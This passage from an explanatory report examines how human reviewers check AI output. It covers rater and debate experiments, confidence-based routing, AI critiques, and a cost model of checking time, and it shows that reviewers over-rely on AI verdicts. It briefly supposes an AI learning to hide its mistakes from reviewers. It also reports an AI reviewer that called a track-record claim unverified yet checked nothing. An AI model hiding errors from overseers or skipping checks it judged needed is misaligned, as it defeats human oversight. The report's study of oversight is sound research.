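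- search results: the assistant's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found
- evidence: the quotes it had selected, copied word for word
- reasoning: the separate claims, with an explanation of how the evidence bears on each
- verdicts: whether the claims and the sentence are accurate
- confidence: a percentage, also described as low, medium or high

Raters who saw the evidence always saw the search results too, and raters who saw the reasoning always saw the search results and the evidence. In the debate condition, raters saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

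| Accuracy compared with no AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | Better | No clear change | Better |
| Evidence, reasoning | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning, confidence | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
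| Verdict, confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts, confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

"Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences.

### More minutes, few more right answers

Raters without AI judged 67.3% of the sentences correctly. With search results alone, they reached 68.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. With the selected evidence as well, they reached 73.3%. Raters were slowest with search results alone. Adding the evidence made them faster, even though they had the same search results to read, but they were still much slower than without AI.

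The researchers suggest that raters with only search results read them carefully, and that those with evidence more often opened the linked pages. Both explanations are plausible, but the published times cover the whole task, not each step. Across the ten groups, raters judged about 14 sentences an hour, or roughly one every four minutes.

Debate gave raters twice as much text as the next longest kind of help, yet they took less time with it than with search results alone. Jain and colleagues suspect that some raters ignored the debate because it was so long. That would explain why debate didn't help when the assistant was right or hurt when it was wrong. The assistant also hadn't been trained to argue both sides, so this was a weak version of debate.

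The benefit of evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. If none of the nine kinds of help worked, there would still be a nearly one in five chance that at least one would show an effect this large, helpful or harmful, by luck. Evidence did significantly better than both debate and verdicts with confidence, but not significantly better than the other kinds of help.

### What verdicts gave and took away

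The assistant's verdicts made raters much more accurate when it was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts judged 86% of sentences correctly when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without AI. The assisted raters' overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies about 45% when the assistant was wrong, compared with 61.5% without AI. The assistant was right about three in five of these sentences, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

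*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. These raters still rejected almost half of the AI's wrong verdicts, but they would have judged more of those sentences correctly without it.

With evidence alone, raters were correct 79.3% of the time when the assistant was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. The 64.0% is slightly, but not significantly, above the 61.5% for raters without AI. The quotes may have been useful even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. Raters who saw only the evidence couldn't adopt the assistant's verdict, as other raters could, so they had to draw their own conclusions.

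Evidence isn't necessarily the best choice for every set of sentences. If raters behaved the same way on easier sentences, showing them the assistant's verdicts with reasoning would produce more right answers than showing them evidence once the assistant was right about three quarters of the time. But at that level of accuracy, copying the assistant's verdict would work about as well. Evidence is most useful where the AI is unreliable, which is also where people's judgement is most needed.

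### Paying raters to be right

Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions (no AI, evidence, and evidence with reasoning and verdicts) with a bonus for accuracy. Raters who judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right earned double their hourly pay.

The bonus slowed raters by about the same number of seconds in all three conditions, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of them. Without AI, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it. In the evidence condition, accuracy was 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it.

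Raters who saw verdicts also continued to over-rely on them. On sentences the assistant got wrong, they did significantly worse than raters who were offered the same bonus but had no AI. The slower raters' failure to catch more of these mistakes suggests that extra time does not automatically mean closer scrutiny of the assistant's output.

The bonus did help raters without AI on the sentences that the assistant had got wrong, which were also harder for people. Their accuracy on these sentences rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, a difference that just reached statistical significance. They may have spent their extra time doing their own research, while raters who saw the assistant's verdicts may have spent theirs rereading an explanation that supported the wrong answer.

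Another possible explanation is that raters who believe the assistant knows more than they do examine its reasoning closely but still follow it, because that seems the safest way to reach 80%. Either way, the time reviewers spend is a poor measure of how well they catch an AI's errors.

The result also conflicts with earlier research, cited by Jain and colleagues, in which higher performance pay reduced over-reliance. The bonus may have been too hard to earn, since the average rater was well below 80%. The assisted groups with a bonus also worked a week later than those without one, though this seems unlikely to explain why verdicts did so much harm.

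### When raters get better at the task

The researchers later returned to the same pool of crowdworkers, who had by then done more fact-checking, some of it for other teams. Raters' accuracy without AI on the 280 uncertain sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, about the same as earlier raters had achieved with evidence.

Evidence no longer helped them. Seeing everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, significantly reduced their accuracy, to 70.0%. Without the confidence scores, the drop was not significant.

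The raters probably improved through practice, although weaker raters may also have been more likely to leave the pool. Either way, help that works for newcomers may be useless or harmful for skilled reviewers. This is a reason to be cautious about the court's Default Assistant, which the researchers tested on students rather than court attorneys.

### Sending only the uncertain sentences to people

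An organisation can use the AI assistant's confidence to decide which outputs people check. Jain and colleagues call this confidence-based hybridisation. If the assistant's confidence in its verdict on a sentence is above a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, several people judge the sentence and the majority decides.

With the threshold at 62%, people judged 280 sentences and the AI decided the other 1,638.

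| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with uncertain sentences going to people without AI help | 89.3% |
| AI, with uncertain sentences going to people who see evidence | 91.3% |

Routing works here because people and the AI do poorly on partly different sentences. On the 280 uncertain sentences, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time without help and 84.5% with evidence, while the AI was right 60.5% of the time.

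Some of that last improvement probably came from practice, because the researchers let everyone who had taken part before join the round with evidence. When they later compared practised raters, routing reached 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to inflate the result.

Routing gives people less to review, but the remaining work is slow. If five people each judge all 280 sentences at about 15 an hour, they need about 95 hours in total. The final set then contains about 70 fewer errors than if the AI had decided everything.

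No rater sees the sentences on which the AI is confident, and the AI gets some of them wrong. The published figures imply about 125 errors among the 1,638 sentences the AI decided and 43 among those that people decided. Roughly three quarters of the errors were therefore in sentences that no rater saw, which matters for planning staffing and audits.

The assistant is an old model by late 2026 standards. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, so people would outperform it on fewer sentences. Routing would still need a confidence score that reliably identifies those sentences.

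### AI that points out flaws

A few years earlier, OpenAI had tested a different kind of help, critiques written by a language model. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for flaws in summaries that answered a question about a longer text. Some also saw the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. An early trial varied the number of critiques.

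| Help | Minutes per summary | Flaws reported per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four AI critiques | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight AI critiques | 6.26 | 1.31 |

The differences in time are small enough to be due to chance. With eight critiques, people reported almost twice as many flaws in the same number of minutes. In the main experiment, the increase was about 50%. People also found more of the flaws deliberately hidden in misleading summaries, 45% compared with 27% without help. The share of reported flaws that were valid hardly changed, so people were not just accepting more bad critiques.

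People used the time they saved on finding one flaw to report others, but this may not be reinvestment, because most of the flaws came from the AI. People with help adopted about as many AI critiques as the number of flaws that others found without it. If their total was 50% higher, they must have added only about half as many flaws of their own as people without help found. As with GPT-4's code reviews, some of that decrease is automatic.

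Two smaller tests in the same project found gains in speed but no clear gains in quality. When the model supported its critiques with highlighted quotes, people saved a little under a minute but didn't find more flaws. Simply highlighting the words that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much time. When people compared answers instead of listing flaws, AI critiques made them faster, but any improvement in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

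OpenAI then built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review each piece of code. The paper's main comparisons are of review quality, so they do not show whether CriticGPT saved the contractors time.

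Contractors with CriticGPT started from its comments, much as the developers in the code review experiment started from GPT-4's. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. Their reviews covered serious problems more completely than reviews by contractors working alone, but no more completely than CriticGPT's. The contractors contributed mainly by removing false or trivial complaints. Their reviews had fewer of these than CriticGPT's, but still more than reviews written without AI.

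The contractors' work therefore seems to have shifted from searching for bugs to checking the AI's claims. This shift may have been worthwhile, because CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than contractors did alone. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time. But as in other code reviews, the number of comments people added doesn't reliably show how hard they looked.

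CriticGPT also helped people find problems in answers that a previous rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in one of these answers, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second reviewers checked flawless-rated answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The comparison favours CriticGPT somewhat, because the first group included only answers that it had criticised. Still, it suggests that pointing people to a specific problem can help them notice what they would miss in an ordinary second review.

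### Newer studies that timed the reviewers

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether judging a critique is easier than judging the original answer. If so, people could supervise difficult work by reviewing an AI's critiques, or its critiques of those critiques. The researchers gave 32 graduates, most with experience labelling data, exam questions that were hard for them. At every level, the participants saw two pieces of AI work and everything that had come before, and chose an answer.

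These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller of the two AI models in the experiment.

| What people judged | Maths: accuracy | Maths: minutes | English: accuracy | English: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they answered alone) | 44% | 23.2 | 34% | 22.4 |
| Two AI answers | 53% | 22.9 | 59% | 17.6 |
| Two critiques of the answers | 56% | 23.9 | 67% | 18.1 |
| Two critiques of the critiques | 55% | 16.6 | 64% | 16.5 |

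In English, people became faster and much more accurate when they had AI answers to judge. In maths, accuracy rose but the time people took hardly changed until the last level, where it fell by seven minutes.

People may have needed less time at that level because the AI had already narrowed the problem down, as Wen and colleagues hoped, or because they relied on the AI more. When people judged critiques of the answers, they were 9 percentage points more accurate than the AI's critiques in maths and 5 points more accurate in English. At the next level, their advantage fell to 4 points in maths and disappeared in English. This drop fits with people relying on the AI more, but the accuracy figures suggest that each is based on only 64 judgements, so a few questions could account for the change.

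*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, a study of AI-made video advertisements, gives clearer evidence that more time alone cannot replace the AI's help. Reviewers took a median of 4.1 minutes per advertisement with the AI's findings and 2.9 minutes without them. They marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes with the findings and 26% without. Reviewers who took at least 4.1 minutes without the findings marked 35% of scenes, while reviewers with the findings marked 65% in the same advertisements.

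Reviewers had to accept or reject every AI finding before they could submit a review, so part of the extra time with AI must have gone into handling its output. This requirement may also have kept them attentive. Working without the findings, one reviewer spent 4.4 minutes per advertisement in the first third of the set but 1.5 in the last third, where they marked half as many scenes. When the same person had earlier reviewed these advertisements with the findings, the share of scenes they marked stayed fairly steady. But a reviewer who got tired and accepted whatever the AI suggested would also mark a steady share.

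### Debate and the judge's own beliefs

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The method could encourage scrutiny because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Recent experiments with human judges have mostly measured accuracy and confidence, so they provide little evidence about how long judges take or how they use that time.

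Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read the debate. In a comparison group, judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy did not improve.

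This is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Judges with mainstream beliefs improved from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after hearing from a single adviser.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether more time for discussion would help. After reading a debate, some judges discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining separate votes worked better than discussion. When the researchers weighted each judge's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

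Extra checking can strengthen a mistaken belief. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people received long answers written by GPT-4 and could research the claims online. Afterwards, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Half also received GPT-4's guidance on checking its claims, but this did not help overall.

In the other experiment, 192 people were told that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and could question it. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. Like debate in the Google DeepMind study, seeing both sides seems to help people reject bad advice but also to make them reject some good advice.

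Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly, perhaps because they asked more about the questions they found hardest. But the result undermines the idea that people with a chatbot did better because they cross-examined it. They could have done well by answering what they knew and accepting the chatbot's answer to everything else.

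Most of these experiments check only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge who rejects a faulty proof because of a harmless step is scored as correct, even though she missed the real mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects problems in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming, with solutions in which experts have marked the specific errors. One set contains arguments that a program is faulty, where the conclusion is correct but the fault is attributed to the wrong part of the program. Timing people as they review such material, with and without AI, would show whether they find more of the actual errors when they spend longer.

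## How much checking is worth a reviewer's time

Reviewers tend to find fewer errors with each extra minute of checking, so even a careful reviewer has to stop at some point. Lijo's simple model shows when stopping makes sense, and why conscientious people may have good reason not to spend the time AI saves them on closer checking. It builds on a theory of search that the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

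### Clock time and later errors

Suppose two analysts each get the same AI-written page of figures from company filings. Writing the page by hand would take 90 minutes. One analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it unchanged and finishes in six. The second analyst saved 28 more minutes, but someone will have to deal with the two wrong figures later. Lijo therefore counts later errors against the time saved.

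Since that cost is often unknown, Lijo calculates the point at which the tool stops paying off:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes, for each extra error. The tool saves time overall only if these errors take less than ten hours each to fix, on average.

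Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. AI saved time on this task only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix, which seems unlikely for advice to a client.

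### When to stop checking

In the model, a reviewer checks an AI's draft that contains at most one error. The same reasoning applies to a colleague's work that an AI has already checked, where the question is whether an error is left. The model uses five quantities:

- V: the minutes the reviewer spends checking
- q: the error rate, or the chance that the draft contains an error
- κ (kappa): the average checking time needed to find an error that is there, in minutes
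- R: the minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds
- c: the minutes an escaped error costs later, which is more than R

If the reviewer looks steadily and has no idea where the error is, the chance of finding it is

P(found) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, a reviewer would find 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

The expected total cost in minutes is the checking time plus the cost of a possible error, which is R if the reviewer finds it and c if she misses it:

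total = V + q × [P(found) × R + P(missed) × c] = V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it reduces the later cost by more than a minute. The reduction per extra minute is q(c − R)/κ × e^(−V/κ), which shrinks as V grows. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If the error rate is at or below q†, even the first moments of a check take more time than they save, so the best checking time is zero.

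If κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, meaning that an escaped error takes up ten hours, then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Error rate of the draft | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Errors that escape, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 5 |

At an error rate of 10%, the first minute of checking saves almost 11 minutes on average, while the thirteenth saves slightly less than one. The last column stays the same at the higher error rates because the reviewer always stops when the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error has fallen to q†, though she reaches that point sooner with a better draft.

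### Speed comes before quality

If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer spends 11.5 fewer minutes checking each draft, but just as many errors get through. Fewer get through only once the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point she stops checking altogether.

Faster checking improves quality, but it doesn't always reduce the time worth spending on checks. Suppose links to the source of each figure halve κ, to 2.5 minutes. Then q† halves to 0.42%, and the number of escaped errors also halves. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At 1%, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checks that used to take too long are now worth doing.

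*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), offers some support for this. They found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited its sources, but that explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. Few of the studies they reviewed measured checking itself, so the evidence that sources work by making people check more is indirect.

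The formula also suggests why reviewers may not spend saved time on more checking. The best checking time depends on the error rate, how hard errors are to find, how much work they take to fix and how much harm they do if missed, not on how much time the AI saved elsewhere. If a tool drafts the comments on the refund change and saves the programmer six minutes, another minute of checking is worth no more than before. If she was already checking for as long as was worthwhile, it makes sense for her to move on to the next change.

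It would be different if she had been stopping early for lack of time, as the Los Angeles court's attorneys may do with four minutes per case. Each extra minute of checking would then still be worth her time, so she would gain by spending the saved time on more checking.

A reviewer may also sensibly check less because the AI has become more reliable. Similarly, the Radboud radiologists spent less time on mammograms that the AI rated low risk. Checking less in this way is displacement, but in the model it doesn't let more errors through as long as the reviewer knows how reliable the AI is.

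### The cost of trusting the AI too much

Suppose the AI's true error rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%. She checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and misses errors in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Because she also makes fewer repairs, she saves about 12 minutes of review time per draft. But the additional missed errors add almost 46 minutes of work per draft later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

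More generally, if a reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still does some checking, the net loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate tenfold leads to a much smaller loss. The reviewer checks for 11.5 minutes longer than she should, but she also catches more errors, so the net loss is only 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate is therefore better off trusting the AI too little than too much.

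A reviewer who stops checking needs good evidence that the error rate is below q†. According to Lijo, she would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. If she found even one error, she would need a larger sample. Few reviewers have such records, and a new version of the AI could make the old ones irrelevant.

### A test with AI reviewers

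Lijo tested parts of the model in an experiment with AI models as reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. They do show how an AI reviewer behaves when the experimenter controls its estimate of the error rate.

The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short briefs with nine financial figures for three companies, some with one planted error. It could look up lines of the original financial statements one at a time. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes spent and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking every line would take nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

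When Lijo limited the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup found more errors than later ones did on average, consistent with the model's assumption. But in the model the reviewer always misses a few errors, and here the reviewer missed none with nine lookups. The experiment therefore could not test whether the number of missed errors stays constant as the AI improves.

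When the prompt stated the true error rate, the reviewer checked more at higher rates, but in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, three quarters of reviews involved no checking. At 5%, just over half covered every line, and at 10% and above, all did. The model's formula correctly predicts more checking at higher error rates, but it wrongly predicts that the increase is smooth.

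In the test of over-trust, the true error rate was 30%.

| | Told 30% | Told 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with no lookups (of 40) | 0 | 29 |
| Average lookups | about 9 | about 2 |
| Briefs in which an error escaped | 0% | 22.5% |

Using the time values set in the prompt, the false figure saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes for escaped errors. All the escaped errors came from reviews in which the reviewer never looked up a line that would have exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure.

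This result is less surprising than it may seem, because a full check was not worthwhile at the stated 3% error rate. The reviewer was mostly acting on the numbers in its prompt. When Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, the result was more worrying. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

### Do people weigh effort against stakes?

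Even without doing any calculation, reviewers may check less when checking is hard and more when mistakes have worse consequences. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers did not tell them how accurate it was.

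When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones, where they could easily check the route. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's route was highlighted, because they could follow the line and see where it went through a wall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to follow and worked no better than the answer alone. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

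The researchers also varied the reward, paying 114 people one cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher.

These results fit the model, in which people check more when errors are easier to find (a smaller κ) or when missing them has worse consequences (a larger c). But the researchers counted the wrong answers people accepted and did not measure checking time, so they could not test the formula itself. They also counted every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance, even on mazes that people might have got wrong on their own. The results may not apply to work such as reading mammograms, which is very different from solving a maze for 50 cents.

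Other experiments suggest that higher stakes help only partly. In Google DeepMind's experiment, raters still over-relied on the AI's verdicts when a bonus doubled their pay. Checking a claim on the web takes much longer than spotting a line through a wall, so the bonus may have been too small to make the extra checking worthwhile.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people logic puzzles and a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. In one experiment with 450 participants, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the money and feedback raised the share of its wrong answers they rejected from 20% to 42%. They still accepted most of its wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

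*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) covers five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about minor visual details in films, and the AI almost always got them wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With these stakes, people who had access to AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was involved. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, but people without AI were right more than a quarter of the time.

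Participants with AI could have avoided losing money by declining every question, but they declined only 8%. People who faced the same stakes without AI declined 41%. The participants with AI were probably far too confident in its answers. In another of the experiments, people with AI reported about twice as much confidence as those without it.

In Lijo's model, how long a reviewer checks depends on the error rate she expects multiplied by what she can save by catching an error. If she underestimates the error rate tenfold, the stakes would have to be about ten times higher for her to check as long as she should. This may be why moderate bonuses do so little to reduce over-trust.

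### Less effort without less time

The model assumes that reviewers know roughly how much time they spend and save. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested this with 1,237 people and 24 short tasks, such as summarising an article or finding spelling mistakes. Some people predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them alone or with GPT-4o.

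Average task times with and without AI did not differ significantly, although people had expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task. AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no time on the easier ones. People predicted quite accurately how long they would need alone, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than they expected.

Participants rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a 7-point scale when they used AI, and the researchers suspect that people mistake saved effort for saved time. One logic problem took nearly two minutes longer with AI because people had to work through a long, confusing answer.

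These tasks all took less than five minutes, and none was a professional review. The researchers excluded wrong and careless answers, so the results don't show whether people became less accurate. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a current one might save more time. But the gap between the time people think they save and the time they actually save doesn't depend only on how good the model is.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found another case in which people's reports of effort did not reflect a change in their behaviour. In *Offloading Score*, they asked 40 developers to build web applications with AI tools in either one hour or four. From recordings of the work, they estimated that the AI had taken over 45% of the steps in the one-hour group and 31% in the four-hour group, yet the two groups reported almost the same mental load.

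Actual savings can also be hard to measure. In METR's later experiment, developers who had taken part in the original trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, but the plausible range runs from 38% faster to 9% slower. Some developers reported much larger gains, but METR treats these reports with caution because developers' own estimates were unreliable in the original trial.

If managers overestimate how much time AI saves, reviewers could end up with less time per case than before. Suppose each reviewer handles 15 cases an hour, or one every four minutes. Their manager raises the target to 20 because he or she believes AI saves a minute per case. If AI actually saves nothing, reviewers now have three minutes for work that still takes four, and checking is probably the easiest part to cut.

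### Where the assumptions fail

A pull request or a court file can contain several errors. If they are all equally hard to find and the reviewer finds each one independently of the others, the same formula works with the expected number of errors in place of q. At the costs used above, a file with two expected errors would be worth about 27 minutes of checking. But some errors are harder to find than others. Once the reviewer has found the obvious ones, the rest take longer, so the model overestimates what more checking would achieve.

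In the model, she also keeps reading for the planned time after finding an error. If each draft has at most one error and she stops when she finds it, slightly fewer errors escape at high error rates (0.6% at 30%, compared with 0.84% at 2%), so slightly more errors would get through with a better AI. If a draft has several errors, stopping at the first one can leave all the others in place.

#### Unknown error rates

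Reviewers rarely know the AI's average error rate, and even if they did, they wouldn't know which answers were wrong. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no estimate of the AI's uncertainty did not check its wrong answers significantly more often than its right ones. With estimates attached to specific relations in the answer, people targeted their checking better, but they still clicked on source links for only 20% of the wrong answers, compared with 12% of the right ones.

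#### Errors that are hard to find

An AI's errors may be harder to find than a person's because its output is fluent and plausible throughout. If finding an error takes an hour on average instead of five minutes, q† rises from 0.85% to just over 10%. Checking a draft that has a 10% chance of being wrong would then not be worthwhile, even though a missed error still wastes ten hours. q† would also rise if an AI learned to hide its mistakes from reviewers.

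Some errors may be impossible to find from the material the reviewer has. If one in five errors is of this kind, then even with the best checking time, errors would escape in about 2.8% of drafts at an error rate of 10%, and in about 1% of drafts at an error rate of 1%. In this case a better AI improves quality as well as speed, because it makes fewer of the errors that reviewers can't catch.

#### Costs that fall on someone else

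The formula gives the best checking time only if the reviewer counts all the time an escaped error wastes. Often little of that time is hers, as when a lawyer files a brief and leaves the judge to discover that a cited case does not exist. Suppose an escaped error wastes ten hours in total but the reviewer counts only one. Her q† rises to 10%, so she has no reason to check a draft with a 10% error rate. Each unchecked draft then takes an hour of other people's time on average. With proper checking, the average total would be about 18 minutes, including the reviewer's own time.

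Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker can do a task herself, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. Both she and her employer benefit when the task succeeds, but the employer has more at stake.

In their main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right alone and the AI gets 65% right. If she is slow at the task and bad at spotting the AI's errors, her best choice is to hand everything to the AI and check none of it. The effort she saves matters more to her than the additional failures, but her employer gets worse work than before. She can make this choice without being lazy or trusting the AI too much, since she knows exactly how accurate it is.

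A small difference in how well a reviewer spots errors can be enough to switch her from careful checking to none. Huang and colleagues also find that a more accurate AI can make some workers' results worse, because it gives them a reason to hand it work they used to do better themselves.

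## Oversight designs that count on human scrutiny

Scalable oversight methods reduce the amount or difficulty of the work that people do, but somebody still has to judge something carefully. This makes it a problem when workers do better by passing on AI output unchecked. Critique, debate, task decomposition and routing by AI confidence differ in what people have to judge and how much time and attention it takes.

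### What people still have to judge

With critique, an AI lists flaws in an answer and a person decides which are real. Saunders and colleagues call it a "key assumption" that judging the help is easier than judging the answer, just as confirming a bug takes less work than finding one. They expected critiques to make people more thorough, and described them as a way to "bootstrap our labelers to be more careful". They did not count on critiques to free up time, and told people to take long enough to cover every possible criticism of a summary in at least 90% of cases. People edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, either because the critiques were good or because people accepted them without much thought.

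*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the judge only has to follow one line of argument. Suppose one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge can settle that point without comparing beaches, weather and prices.

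A mathematical example shows how much work this could save. Suppose an AI states that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, and also how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opposing AI identifies which one. The first AI then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge has checked 20 additions and whether that number is prime.

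Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to fairly quick computations could settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters were perfect. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this result only as an analogy, because they do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in that class.

They also write that "human time is expensive", so they would train a model to predict human verdicts and let it judge most debates. Any carelessness in the human verdicts would then carry over to debates that no person reads.

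Later researchers made allowances for judges' limited attention. Carro and colleagues capped each turn at 100 words to keep judges attentive, so a full debate takes about three minutes to read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities instead of a plain verdict, so they could report low confidence when a debate had not helped them. This design assumes only that judges can avoid being confidently wrong, not that they can resolve every debate.

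Task decomposition splits a hard judgement into smaller ones. In proposals such as iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, people train AI on simple tasks they can evaluate, then use it to help them evaluate harder ones. Reviewers need enough time for each piece and must also check that the pieces together support the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on 50 pieces and a reviewer judges each one correctly 99% of the time, she has only a 61% chance of getting all of them right.

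Routing by AI confidence removes most items from people's workload but leaves them with the ones the AI is least confident about. Jain and colleagues hoped that their warnings about misleading output would make raters of these items "engage more critically with the assistant", but they also tested for over-reliance.

When an AI's confidence determines which of its answers people review, the amount of review needed depends on how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

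### A time budget for one reviewer

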